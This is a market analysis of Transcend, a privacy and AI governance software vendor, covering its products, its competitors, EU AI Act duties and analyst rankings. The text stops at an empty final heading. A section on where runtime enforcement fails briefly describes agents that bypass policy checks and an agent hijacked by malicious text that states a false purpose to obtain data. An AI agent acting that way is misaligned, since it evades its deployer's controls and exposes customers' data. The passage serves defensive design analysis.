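# Transcend's position in the market for AI compliance and governance software

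## How privacy-software companies came to sell AI governance

Transcend is a software company in the San Francisco Bay Area that automates privacy work. Its products run inside a customer's data systems, where they delete a person's records on request, send each person's refusal of consent to the systems that use the data, and log what happened. The company has also sold AI governance software since 2023, and it now sells controls on what AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) may do. It is unrelated to other companies with the same name, including a maker of engineering-design software.

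Ben Brook and Mike Farrell founded Transcend in 2017, after meeting as computer science undergraduates at Harvard. Transcend says they had wondered whether they could get their personal data back from apps such as Spotify, Uber and Fitbit, and found that they mostly could not. The membership site Patreon became the first customer in 2019, a year after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took full effect. In May 2024 the investment firm StepStone Group led a $40 million Series B, which Transcend (2024) said brought its total funding to nearly $90 million. Axios reported in *Data privacy platform lands $40M* (2024) that Transcend had grown from a tool for consumers into a suite for businesses, and would use the money to compete with OneTrust and other established privacy vendors.

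### Privacy software and AI governance software

Privacy management software helps a company comply with privacy law. It starts from a data map, a list of the systems that hold personal data and what each one holds. When someone makes a data subject request (a legal request to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them), the software looks up which systems have that person's records, sends the instruction to each and keeps proof that it ran. Consent management tools record what each person has agreed to or refused and pass that choice to the systems that use the data. Assessment tools hold the questionnaires in which staff record the risks of a new use of data. Transcend sold all of these by December 2023. It advertised 14 modules, but the announcement described 13 and the funding post five months later listed 12, so vendors' numbers may be unreliable.

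An AI governance platform does for AI systems much of what this software does for databases. It inventories an organisation's AI systems, assesses their risks, applies policies to them and keeps evidence of compliance. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gives nearly the same list in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). She also expects runtime enforcement, which means checking the actions of a system or agent against the rules as they happen and blocking any that break them.

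The law treats developers, which build and train AI models, differently from deployers, which use them in their own business. A bank that buys a program to screen job applicants is a deployer, and the firm that built the program is the developer. EU law calls developers "providers", and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also equates the two terms. The legal term is slightly wider, since under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* it also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. A company can be both a developer and a deployer at once, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

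### Why the privacy vendors moved

Privacy-software companies began moving into AI governance in 2023, as businesses adopted ChatGPT and its competitors. In *5 Qs with Ron De Jesus, Chief Privacy Officer of Transcend* (2024), De Jesus told the Center for Data Innovation that virtually every enterprise was trying to bring in AI tools, but many felt they lacked the structures to do so responsibly. Transcend (2023) had made the same case when it launched Pathfinder, its first AI product. It cited figures from the consultancy Accenture showing that 80% of companies planned to invest more in responsible AI, but only 6% felt they had appropriate governance in place.

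Privacy vendors could meet that demand quickly because they already held much of the information needed. Anyone drawing up a register of AI systems needs to know which of them handle personal data, and the data map is the obvious place to look. Transcend's assessment module, for example, was linked to its data inventory and held privacy impact assessments, supplier reviews and AI risk assessments, each with its own template.

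Transcend's rivals also extended their existing products to AI. Eric Andrews, a Securiti vice-president, presented the company's AI product as an extension of its data platform that applied the same automated privacy workflows to AI, according to *Securiti launches AI governance discovery tool*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's association. OneTrust built its first AI governance product on the trust-management software it already sold, as LaCasse reported in *Trust intelligence vendor launches AI Governance solution*. Three years later, in September 2026, OneTrust announced CORIE, a layer for governing AI agents that uses information from a customer's existing privacy, consent, risk and data programmes, according to a press release that IT Business Net published as *OneTrust CORIE™ Governs AI Agents at Machine Speed* (2026).

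The vendors also knew the buyer, because someone in the customer's privacy office had already approved their software, connected it to company systems and paid for it. That person was a natural first contact for selling an AI product. The evidence for this is more circumstantial. The IAPP covered the OneTrust and Securiti launches as news for its members, and Transcend chose the association's 2026 summit to demonstrate its own AI assistant.

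Privacy software is still not sufficient for AI governance. A data map records where personal data sits, but it cannot show whether a hiring model is biased. Kornutick argues that traditional compliance tools cannot handle risks such as automated decisions in real time, and Brook said in 2023 that a company with policies and committees but no technical control over its data was "still flying blind". Both have a commercial interest, since Gartner sells research and Brook sells software.

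### What EU law asks of deployers, and when

The EU AI Act of 2024 gave the vendors a legal argument. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 26 lists what a deployer of such a system must do. The law firm summary Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) gives the core of it:

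- use the system according to its instructions
- assign competent people to oversee it, and support them
- look after the quality of the data
- monitor how the system operates
- where a risk appears, inform those concerned and suspend use

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and requires public authorities to register. Taylor Wessing also lists duties to tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them and to carry out a data protection impact assessment where applicable. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. VDE, a German engineering association, lists these deployers as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that check creditworthiness, and insurers that price life and health cover.

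Deployers' duties clearly overlap with privacy work on notices, registrations and above all impact assessments, which privacy software already produced for GDPR. The overlap is much weaker for human oversight, because a deployer has to find a competent person itself. Vendors have not always distinguished deployers' duties from providers'. In its 2024 funding post, Transcend wrote that the Act required "AI providers and deployers" to produce detailed technical documentation of how they collected and cleaned data, but Steptoe's list of deployers' duties does not include this requirement.

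The Article 26 duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products such as medical devices.

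Deployers' current duties are lighter. They must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The Portuguese law firm VdA distinguishes deployers' transparency duties from providers' duty to mark AI-generated content, which has applied to older systems only since 2 December. White & Case advises companies to use the extra time to check their AI inventories against newly banned uses and to keep records of staff training, two tasks that governance platforms handle.

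Companies have therefore been buying compliance software before the duty takes effect. Stan (2026) argues in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* that automated compliance sells "because the duty is heavy and the checking is thin", and no one wants to be caught when checking gets stricter. Her evidence for thin checking is the 36-person EU unit that supervises frontier models. That unit deals with the makers of the largest models, so its size is weak evidence of how closely anyone will inspect an ordinary bank or retailer. Companies also face commercial pressure, which the delay does not affect. Brook has said that large customers will not sign contracts with AI suppliers who cannot prove what they do with the customer's data.

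### The rivals and their owners

OneTrust, founded in 2016, started with privacy programmes. It bought a British cookie-consent product, grew as companies prepared for GDPR and California's privacy law, and later added supplier risk and AI governance, according to Captain Compliance's *OneTrust Sold in Private Equity Deal* (2025). Captain Compliance is a competitor, and its headline is wrong because nobody had announced a deal, as the post acknowledges. The post cites a report in The Information that OneTrust, last valued at $4.5 billion, had talked to private equity buyers. In February 2026 OneTrust replaced its founder, Kabir Barday, with John Heyman as chief executive and kept Barday on the board (OneTrust, 2026). There has been no public sign of a completed sale since. In November OneTrust announced an AI inventory alongside consent tools and better defences against automated privacy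 requests (IT Business Net, *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows*, 2026).

BigID and Securiti both started from data discovery, which means finding where sensitive data is stored. BigID scanned a company's systems, identified the person each record belonged to, and then sold tools for acting on the results, such as deletion and consent, according to Sacra's investor research in *BigID Moving From Discovery To Remediation*. In March 2026 it combined those tools with AI privacy governance in a single platform (BigID, 2026). BigID appears to remain independent. Riverwood Capital led its $60 million Series E, and Silver Lake Waterman and Advent International also invested, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riverwood Capital as Lead Investor in Series E Round*.

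Securiti built a platform for data discovery, security and privacy, and extended it to AI. Veeam, a data backup and recovery company, completed its purchase of Securiti for $1.725 billion on 11 December 2025, took on 600 employees and made the founder, Rehan Jalil, its president of security and AI (Veeam, 2025). IAPP's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest* counted this and the sale of TrustArc, an older privacy vendor, as the field's first major acquisitions in some years. According to a Captain Compliance post, Insight Partners owns Veeam and is a major investor in OneTrust, which would give one investment firm a stake in two of Transcend's main competitors. However, the same post also lists Veeam among Blackstone's purchases.

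Credo AI and Holistic AI had no privacy business to extend. Navrina Singh founded Credo AI and still runs it with venture backing, and the company focuses entirely on AI governance. Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* traces that company to University College London, where Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim researched AI risk. They started the firm in 2020 and are still its joint chief executives, now based in California, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). The public record shows no announced sale of either firm.

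### Transcend's changing description of itself

Transcend has kept its founders and most of its original products, but has changed how it describes itself about twice a year. At the Pathfinder launch in August 2023, it called itself "the global technology governance company for enterprise data", a phrase aimed at executives responsible for technology across a whole business. It soon emphasized privacy again, calling itself an "all-in-one data privacy and governance platform" in December and a "next-generation data privacy platform" for its Series B. It was now addressing privacy teams tired of their old software. The customer quoted in the funding post was an in-house privacy lawyer at LG Electronics.

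By August 2025 Transcend marketed itself as "privacy infrastructure" and "data permissioning infrastructure". It promised to speed up sales for companies that sell AI to other businesses. Its products included Do Not Train, a signal that a person's or customer's data must not be used to train AI models. Transcend had also begun selling to marketing departments, and the same year it accepted an award from ADWEEK, an advertising trade magazine, as a "user data infrastructure platform" that helps brands personalise what they show people.

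In March 2026 Transcend described itself as "the compliance layer for customer data" and named chief information officers and chief privacy officers as its audience. Later that year, when it published a survey of senior IT and business leaders, it described itself as the autonomous "can I use this data?" platform. The new label left out compliance and was addressed more to people who want to use data than to those who guard it.

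Transcend's website currently describes it as both a "data decision infrastructure company" and an "autonomous agent and data control platform". The second description is aimed at teams that deploy AI agents. These are most likely engineering and security teams, because Transcend contrasts its newest product, Rails, with the identity tools and gateways they buy. Transcend dates this change in audience to 2025, when it says it expanded beyond privacy teams to technology and digital departments. Its marketing copy is good evidence of which teams it hopes to sell to, but doesn't reliably show which ones sign the contracts.

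### The size of the market

Gartner has published two different forecasts for 2026. In February it expected spending on AI governance to reach $492 million that year and pass $1 billion by 2030. In August Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for AI governance platforms in 2026 and $462 million in 2027, as one segment of a $2.8 billion market for securing AI. Gartner did not explain the difference in either announcement. The February forecast implies growth of roughly 20% a year to 2030, while the August forecast implies 68% growth in 2027 alone.

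Both figures are small compared with the size of the companies competing for the money. Veeam paid three and a half times February's figure for Securiti, a price that makes sense only if it was buying a data security and privacy business that also sold AI governance. According to Captain Compliance, OneTrust said in May 2024 that it would soon pass $500 million in annual recurring revenue, which is more than Gartner expects all customers together to spend on AI governance in 2026. Privacy and risk products must still bring in much of OneTrust's income, and probably much of Transcend's too.

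In August, Gartner forecast that major vendors were likely to keep their lead in AI governance platforms, because these platforms often build on governance and data systems that customers already run. It expected those vendors either to add AI features or to integrate specialist products. Collibra, which has more than 700 customers, did the latter in October 2026 when it bought trail ML, a three-year-old Munich startup whose software checks AI systems against the AI Act and blocks agents that break policy. Kornutick had warned buyers in February that a startup's product may not survive an acquisition. Transcend is among the smaller firms, having raised less than a tenth of the $1 billion or more that Captain Compliance attributes to OneTrust. Gartner sees more room for newcomers in a neighbouring segment, AI usage control, which it expects to be larger ($433 million in 2026) and to grow faster.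 A company that now sells control over agents may end up competing there as well.

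## What Transcend's products control and what its rivals' products control

Most of Transcend's AI products control what a customer's AI systems may do with personal data. Agentic Assist instead uses AI to do the customer's privacy work.

### Transcend's AI products since 2023

Pathfinder was a software layer between a company and the language models it called. Brook (2023) described it as a single technical control on the data going into and out of AI models, with monitoring, alerts and predefined policies. At first only selected early-access customers could use it, and Transcend was still promoting it in 2024 as patent-pending middleware. Transcend no longer seems to sell it under that name, though the company does not appear to have announced withdrawing it. Pathfinder was missing from the product lists on Transcend's home page in August 2026 and in its documentation index, *The Comprehensive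 Privacy Platform*, in November.

Do Not Train works on individual records, so a company selling AI to other businesses can promise a particular customer not to train models on that customer's data. Deep Deletion finds a customer's data across a company's systems, deletes it and keeps proof of the deletion. Transcend announced "expanded availability" of both in August 2025, when some AI companies were already using them.

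Neither product removes what a model has already learned. A model trained on someone's emails can retain patterns from them after the company deletes the emails, and removing those patterns takes a separate technique called machine unlearning. Transcend offered help with unlearning alongside Do Not Train on an older page, *Privacy Solutions for AI Companies*. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the current product page, *Encoded AI Governance*, mentions it. *Encoded AI Governance* promises deletion from databases, warehouses and "AI pipelines". A person who opts out after a model has been trained is therefore protected only from later training runs.

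In March 2026 Transcend launched Agentic Assist, an AI assistant for privacy teams, and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way for AI assistants to use outside tools, and the server lets staff operate Transcend from Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot. Transcend said in the launch announcement that Agentic Assist could complete assessments, sort website cookies and fulfil data subject requests, unlike agents that only make recommendations. But Transcend's documentation page, *Agentic Assist*, lists only two skills, drafting assessment answers and proposing cookie categories, and a person must approve each draft before it takes effect. The assistant may save a privacy team a lot of time, but it doesn't control any other AI system its customer runs.

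Policy Engine followed in beta in July 2026. It is a policy-as-code product, in which companies write their rules as if/then statements that software can evaluate automatically. Transcend's *Introducing policy engine* groups the inputs under business policy (such as not marketing on Sundays), regulation (such as age limits or the expiry of consent) and each customer's preferences. According to Transcend's *Policy Engine*, the product's users are Fortune 500 companies that were already Transcend customers. One of them owns several store brands and needed to know whether consent given to one brand covered another.

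Rails extends these checks from data to actions. Transcend's *Ben Brook* page dates it to October 2026. Before an agent spends money, exports data or deletes anything, Rails returns a decision to allow, deny or escalate the action, according to Transcend's *Encoded AI Agent Controls*. It also has a kill switch.

Transcend's earlier product, Pathfinder, sat in the path of the data. Policy Engine operates "as a runtime API, not as a gateway", in Transcend's words, so a customer's systems call it only when they need a decision. This makes Policy Engine easier to add to existing systems, but the customer must make sure every system calls it when a decision is needed.

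### One decision, step by step

Transcend's example for Rails is a retargeting agent, a program that advertises to people who have already visited or bought from a business. Suppose a clothing retailer's agent tries to add three customers to an advertising audience on a social network. The retailer, customers and rules are invented, but the steps follow Transcend's public descriptions.

1. The agent calls the decision API and identifies itself, the customer, the action and the purpose. Transcend's *For Engineering & Product Teams* describes this API as "MCP-native", so an agent can call it in the same way as its other tools.
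2. The software looks up the customer's consent record. Transcend's *Query preferences for multiple users* shows that a company can search these records by person, by date of last update and by system metadata.
3. The software applies the law where the customer lives, then the retailer's own rules.
4. The agent receives an answer, within milliseconds by Transcend's account.
5. The software logs the answer, the reason and the name of an accountable owner.

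| | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | Retargeting agent, advertising | Retargeting agent, advertising | Retargeting agent, advertising |
| Consent record | Opted in | Opted out of sale | No choice recorded |
| Jurisdiction | Germany: consent needed | California: opt-out binding | California: allowed by default |
| Business rule | None applies | None applies | Open complaint: ask the owner |
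| Answer | Allow | Deny | Escalate |

The log entry for Customer C might show the time, the agent, the head of customer marketing as owner, the answer "escalate", and the reason, which is that California's default permits the action but an open complaint puts it on hold. Transcend stresses that the log separates an "allowed" based on a customer's explicit choice from one based on a legal default. A pharmaceutical company using the beta needed that distinction because it might have to defend its decisions.

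The agent still has to obey Policy Engine's answer. *What is policy part two policy engines*, from Open Policy Agent, an open-source project that makes a general-purpose policy engine, explains that such designs are meant to separate policy decisions from policy enforcement. The engine decides, and the system that called it enforces. Transcend sets a stricter standard for its competitors in *Encoded AI governance* (2026), which argues that a rule is only documentation if a system can ignore it. By that test, Policy Engine counts as governance only where the customer has built its systems so that they can't proceed without an "allow".

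### What Sombra does

Sombra is the gateway that connects Transcend to a customer's systems. A customer can run it on its own servers, so that Sombra holds the keys to those systems instead of Transcend. Transcend's documentation gives the example of exporting someone's support tickets from Zendesk, a customer-service program. Transcend's cloud service sends a request to Sombra, which authorises it, adds the Zendesk key and forwards it. Sombra encrypts the tickets that come back, and only an authorised person's device can decrypt them. Deleting a person's records requires a cryptographically signed token from that person or from an approved administrator, so Transcend can't order a deletion by itself.

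Transcend's marketing claim that it never sees the data or the keys is true only of the self-hosted version of Sombra. Customers can check this claim themselves, because Transcend makes the source code available for review. Transcend also offers to host Sombra, and its documentation acknowledges that it then has "the means to decrypt the data". Company policy forbids Transcend from doing so, and Transcend says that technical measures prevent it. Sombra mainly protects customers from Transcend itself and does not assess whether an agent is using the data well.

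### The same agent under the rivals' products

OneTrust's process would start before the retailer launched the agent. Staff would enter the agent in an inventory, complete an assessment and obtain approval, and OneTrust would keep the evidence. Credo AI also works mainly from an inventory, but organises it by use case. The retailer would record "advertising to past customers" as a use case, and Credo AI would map it to the applicable laws and standards and list the evidence each requires.

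BigID and Securiti would first scan the retailer's data to show which tables hold email addresses and purchase histories and who can access them. Staff could then remove access that the agent doesn't need. Securiti also sells what it calls firewalls for language models, which inspect prompts, retrieved documents and responses as they pass. Holistic AI would test the model's behaviour, for instance checking whether the agent offers discounts to men more often than to women, and would keep monitoring it after launch.

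The table relies on the vendors' own descriptions of their products.

| Vendor | What it inspects | When it acts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcend (Policy Engine, Rails) | An agent's request, consent, law and business rules | When the agent asks, before it acts | A log of answers, reasons and owners |
| OneTrust | Descriptions of AI systems and signals from running ones | Before launch and, it says, at runtime | Inventory, assessments, approvals |
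| BigID | Stored data and access rights | During scans | Data map, record of access fixes |
| Securiti | Stored data, access rights, prompts and responses | During scans and as prompts pass | Data map, firewall logs |
| Credo AI | Use cases and the evidence staff supply | Before launch and at reviews | Register, requirements matched to laws |
| Holistic AI | A model's behaviour | In tests and in later monitoring | Test results, alerts |

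These products would catch different mistakes. A register of use cases or a bias test would miss Customer B's opt-out because it concerns one person on one day, but Transcend's check would catch it. However, Transcend's check would allow a discount that went mostly to men, as long as every customer had agreed to advertising.

Ordinary access controls can also be too coarse for agents, as Transcend argues. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026), the software consultancy Evil Martians reports that its AI assistant, which had read-only access to a database, could still return peer review scores. ("Rails" here is the web framework Ruby on Rails, not Transcend's product.) Read-only access stopped the assistant from changing data, but not from disclosing it. Evil Martians solved the problem by making the assistant's database access follow the application's existing permissions. The case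 supports Transcend's argument, but it also shows that a capable engineering team can sometimes fix the problem without buying a governance platform.

### Does OneTrust manage only the policy?

Transcend's *Automated policy enforcement with real-time evidence* tells privacy teams, "OneTrust manages the policy. Transcend manages the data." This no longer matches what OneTrust claims to sell. In June, OneTrust (2026) said that its software enforces rules in development, deployment and runtime, and connects directly to platforms where companies build and run models, such as AWS SageMaker, Databricks and Google Vertex. CORIE, its layer for AI agents, also uses consent information, which is close to Transcend's own business.

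OneTrust's June announcement is vague about what its software does at runtime. The company promises consistent guardrails but doesn't explain what they block. It describes signals, such as hallucinations and drift (a gradual change in a model's results), that are meant to let teams act before a problem becomes an incident. That sounds more like alerting a person than blocking something automatically.

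Transcend manages policy too, since it sells assessments and a data inventory. It differs from OneTrust mostly in emphasis. OneTrust's June announcement focuses on the platforms where models run, while Transcend focuses on the databases and marketing tools that hold customer records. A buyer could test the slogan by asking both companies to block the same forbidden action in a trial.

### Where runtime enforcement fails

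A runtime check works only on the calls that reach it. If a hypothetical company's agents make one million data calls a day and 95% go through the check, 50,000 calls a day go unchecked. Even at 99.9%, 1,000 would. The unchecked calls are unlikely to be a random sample, because a trial agent or an old script with its own database password is easy to forget and may be riskier than average. The log won't show these calls, because it contains only those that reached the check.

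Transcend says every new agent inherits Transcend's governance "the moment it connects", but this doesn't cover agents that never connect. The best remedy is probably to take database passwords away from agents and make them go through a gateway that runs the check. A self-hosted Sombra might work as this gateway, since it already holds keys. The company also needs a rule for when the check breaks. GitHub's *Agent Safety* guidelines recommend failing closed, which means denying the action if the check returns an error or an unclear answer. If a customer's own code calls the API, the customer's engineers have to build this in.

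A wrong or outdated consent record causes a different kind of failure. If 1% of the 950,000 checked calls in the invented example relied on an outdated record, 9,500 answers a day would rest on bad information, and each would look normal in the log. Transcend warns that when a changed permission takes days or weeks to reach other systems, models train on data they should not have. Its own products don't rule this out, since its documentation for updating preferences describes a setting, off by default, that skips the workflows a change would normally trigger. One reviewer on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace also complained that many of Transcend's integrations "are just email notifications". If so, a changed permission doesn't reach those systems until somebody reads the email.

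Rules can also be wrong. Transcend's selling point is that a new rule applies to every agent's next action without anyone changing the agents' code, so a mistaken rule takes effect just as fast. Some rules are also hard to write as if/then statements. One of Transcend's examples is a policy against advertising a product to someone whose behaviour suggests that they are trying to quit it. Another model would have to guess the person's state of mind, and Policy Engine would apply the rule based on that guess even if it was wrong.

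The stated purpose of a request is another weak point. Policy Engine checks an agent's stated purpose against the rules, but Transcend's public descriptions don't explain how it verifies that purpose. An agent hijacked by malicious text could request a record "for customer service" and then use it for something else. Rails might catch the misuse if the agent had to ask again before exporting the data.

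Harmful outputs that break no data rule are the hardest failures to catch with data controls. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without using any personal data, and a retargeting agent can write a false claim about a product for people who consented to receive its ads. To find these failures, a company would need to test the model's behaviour or have a person review its output.

### Microsoft's free alternative to Rails

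Rails also competes with free software. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source project under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and modify the code. Its policy engine intercepts each action before an agent carries it out and, according to Microsoft, adds less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. The toolkit also includes agent identities, approval workflows, a kill switch and tools for collecting compliance evidence, so it overlaps with most of what Transcend advertises for Rails.

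The toolkit hooks into the frameworks that developers use to build agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, so the check runs as part of the agent. A separate API depends on somebody remembering to call it. The toolkit still doesn't cover agents that a team builds without it, and Microsoft itself cautions that no security layer is "a silver bullet".

Transcend's main advantage is its consent data. Microsoft's announcement doesn't describe a store of customers' preferences, so a retailer using the toolkit would have to connect its own before it could honour Customer B's opt-out. For an agent that handles customer records, making that connection takes substantial work, which is a good reason to pay for Rails. The case for Rails is much weaker for an agent that writes code or manages servers, because those tasks rarely involve consent.

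### The evidence on performance

Most independent evidence about Transcend's software comes from user reviews, mainly of its older privacy tools. In July 2026, *Transcend Reviews*, on the software review site G2, showed an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 112 reviews and listed Transcend under consent management. G2 labels at least one of those reviews, from 2024, as incentivised and as the result of an invitation on the seller's behalf. TrustRadius' *Transcend* gives a score of 6 out of 10, but from only two reviews.

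The written comments are more useful than the scores. In 2024 one customer reported that Transcend had fully automated its data subject requests and saved hours of work a week, but that some pages took three minutes to load. A legal and compliance manager at a media company gave Transcend full marks on Gartner Peer Insights in November 2025 but asked for a better interface and finer controls. The reviews are reasonable evidence that the deletion and consent tools work for many customers, and that setting them up can be hard.

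There is little evidence for the AI products beyond Transcend's own claims. The company advertises 174 billion automated data decisions and 418 million "operations and agents governed", but these figures don't show how many decisions were correct. It hasn't named the Fortune 500 companies that use Policy Engine. The Rails page carries one testimonial, from Jess Webster Francis, an associate director for cybersecurity, privacy and AI governance, who says the spending controls alone pay for the platform. There appears to be no public, independent test of how often Policy Engine or Rails blocks a forbidden action, or of how many calls in a real deployment bypass them.

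## Where analysts place Transcend and its competitors

Because there are no public tests of Transcend's AI controls, buyers have to rely largely on analyst firms' vendor rankings. IDC rates Transcend highly as privacy software, but Gartner left it out of its first ranking of AI governance platforms, in June 2026.

### How analysts make a ranking

Gartner, Forrester and IDC sell research and advice to companies that buy technology. Their vendor rankings are called the Magic Quadrant, the Forrester Wave and the IDC MarketScape, respectively. Analysts at all three firms follow similar steps. They define a market, decide which vendors qualify, collect evidence on those vendors, score them against a list of criteria and plot the scores on a chart.

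IDC has published much of its method for assessing AI governance platforms. To qualify for *IDC MarketScape* (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025), a vendor needed at least 25 customers using its platform, a product that had been on sale for a year, and business in North America and one other region. The platform had to cover traditional machine learning, generative AI and agents, although features planned for 2025 also counted. The analysts based their scores on vendor surveys and interviews, public information and users' experiences. They didn't test the software as part of this method, so a high score is not evidence that a product blocks what it should.

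Gartner's Magic Quadrant plots Ability to Execute on the vertical axis and Completeness of Vision on the horizontal. Ability to Execute covers how well a vendor delivers now, including its product, finances, sales and customer support. Completeness of Vision covers how well the vendor's plans fit the direction in which Gartner expects the market to go. Leaders score well on both axes, Challengers are stronger on execution, Visionaries are stronger on vision, and Niche Players score well on neither. IDC's chart also plots current capabilities against strategy for the next three to five years. On either chart, a vendor can therefore gain a good position partly through plans it has not yet carried out.

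Vendors then use the results in their marketing. A vendor needs a reprint licence from Forrester to show the Wave chart or a badge, but can quote up to three statements without a licence. Forrester forbids vendors to show competitors' scores or to describe a result as an award. Vendors that did badly have little reason to announce it, so the public record contains more good results than bad ones.

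Licensing also creates a conflict of interest, because a vendor is more likely to buy a licence after a good result. *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) includes a general statement that Gartner's analysts work "without input or influence from any third party". Nothing in the public material on these rankings shows that a payment changed a vendor's position. Gartner describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact, although vendors' headlines rarely convey that.

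On 17 June 2026, Trustible (2026), a small vendor, announced that Gartner had "recognized" it with an honourable mention, and quoted Gartner's description of its product. Five weeks later, Trustible reissued the release. It used "mentioned" in the headline, removed the description, and began several claims with "in our view". Trustible gave no reason for the changes, but Gartner's rules on quotation would explain them.

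### Transcend's position in privacy software

IDC named Transcend a Leader in privacy compliance software in November 2025, up from the lower category of Major Player in 2023. OneTrust, BigID and DataGrail were also Leaders in 2025, so at least a quarter of the 16 vendors assessed (OneTrust, 2025) received that rating. DataGrail had already been a Leader in 2023, according to *DataGrail Named a Leader in the 2025 IDC MarketScape* (Estrin, 2025).

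IDC, as quoted by Transcend (2025), mostly praises the company's privacy work. It cites consent management, data mapping, automated data subject requests and network-level blocking of unauthorised trackers, as well as more than 200 ready-made integrations. Customers told IDC that setup had gone especially well compared with their earlier privacy projects.

Some user reviews are less positive, including the complaint on AWS that many integrations only send an email. Both accounts could be accurate, since a count of integrations doesn't show how much each one does. The reason for Transcend's promotion is also unclear. One of the sentences Transcend quotes from the 2025 report, that it "fully automates many of the cumbersome and menial aspects of compliance", also appeared in the 2023 report.

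IDC's profiles cover challenges as well as strengths. The Microsoft profile, for example, lists dependence on a single vendor as a challenge. Transcend's announcement quotes no challenges, and readers must give the company their contact details to download the excerpt.

Transcend's quotations also contain no praise for its AI governance. OneTrust reports that IDC listed its "deep AI governance" as a strength, and BigID quotes praise for its breadth across privacy, security and AI governance. Transcend was selling AI products by then and would probably have quoted similar praise if IDC had offered it.

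Forrester compared nine privacy vendors in the last quarter of 2025. BigID's *The Nine Providers That Matter Most And How They Stack Up* announces that BigID was a Leader but doesn't name the rest. OneTrust was also a Leader and reports the highest scores for both strategy and current offering. It is unclear whether Transcend was among the nine. Forrester used eight criteria related to AI, so privacy rankings now partly measure AI governance. OneTrust received top marks in seven of the eight.

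The research firm QKS Group included Transcend in its 2025 comparison of privacy software, alongside OneTrust, BigID, Securiti and Relyance AI. This suggests that its analysts see these companies as competitors in privacy.

### The AI governance rankings

Gartner defines AI governance platforms as tools that let an organisation set, approve and enforce its responsible AI rules for all its AI systems and agents from one place. More than 100 vendors market such capabilities, but Gartner found that few products met the full needs of large organisations, according to a passage quoted by Holistic AI. Monitaur reported that only 13 vendors worldwide met the criteria for the first Magic Quadrant.

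IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* names all 13, and OneTrust describes where each one sits on the chart:

- **Leaders:** IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo
- **Challenger:** Holistic AI
- **Visionaries:** OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI and Monitaur
- **Niche Players:** SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot

Transcend, BigID and Securiti are not on the chart. BigID appears in a related Gartner ranking, for data and analytics governance platforms, and reports that it was a Challenger there in 2026.

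Gartner's companion report scores the products themselves on 13 capabilities and four uses, and its results differ from the chart. Holistic AI says it scored highest of all 13 vendors for AI risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, and in the top three for governing AI agents, with 3.81. A buyer who mainly needs risk and compliance features could therefore reasonably prefer Holistic AI to any of the three Leaders.

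Forrester had ranked ten AI governance vendors a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025. Its 19 criteria, which Collibra lists in full, range from an AI asset catalogue and compliance audits to pricing. Credo AI and IBM were the only Leaders, according to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025* (2025), a third-party summary. Credo AI received top marks in 12 criteria. Collibra and Monitaur were Strong Performers, one category below.

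Forrester and Gartner disagree about Credo AI. According to OneTrust, Gartner's chart places it low among the Visionaries. Spotlight reports that Forrester found starting with governance as the core mission to be the best predictor of a complete product. Gartner's Leaders, however, include IBM and ServiceNow, two large companies that started in other businesses. Gartner's execution axis probably favours vendors with established sales and support operations, though a year of product changes may also explain some of the difference.

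IDC assessed 20 AI governance vendors in December 2025, and its Leaders included Microsoft and IBM. The public excerpt on Microsoft names none of the others. Gartner's November 2025 Market Guide lists representative vendors without ranking them. Monitaur (*2025 Gartner® Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms (AIGPs)*, 2025), Airia (2025) and Credo AI have all announced that they are in it. It is unclear whether Transcend is in the guide.

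In the table below, "not evaluated" means that the ranking didn't include the vendor, and "unknown" means that public sources don't establish whether it did.

| Vendor | IDC privacy, Nov 2025 | Forrester privacy, Q4 2025 | Forrester AI governance, Q3 2025 | IDC AI governance, Dec 2025 | Gartner AI governance, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcend | Leader | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not evaluated |
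| OneTrust | Leader | Leader | Not evaluated | Unknown | Visionary |
| BigID | Leader | Leader | Unknown | Unknown | Not evaluated |
| Securiti | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not evaluated |
| Credo AI | Unknown | Unknown | Leader | Unknown | Visionary |
| Holistic AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Challenger |
| IBM | Unknown | Unknown | Leader | Leader | Leader |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Leader | Not evaluated |
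| Truyo | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Leader |
| Relyance AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Niche Player |

Gartner published no score for Transcend, so its chart can't show whether Transcend is better or worse than Relyance AI, which Gartner placed near the bottom. IDC named Microsoft a Leader, but Microsoft was missing from Gartner's chart six months later, which suggests that absence from a chart is a poor guide to quality.

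### Why Gartner left Transcend out

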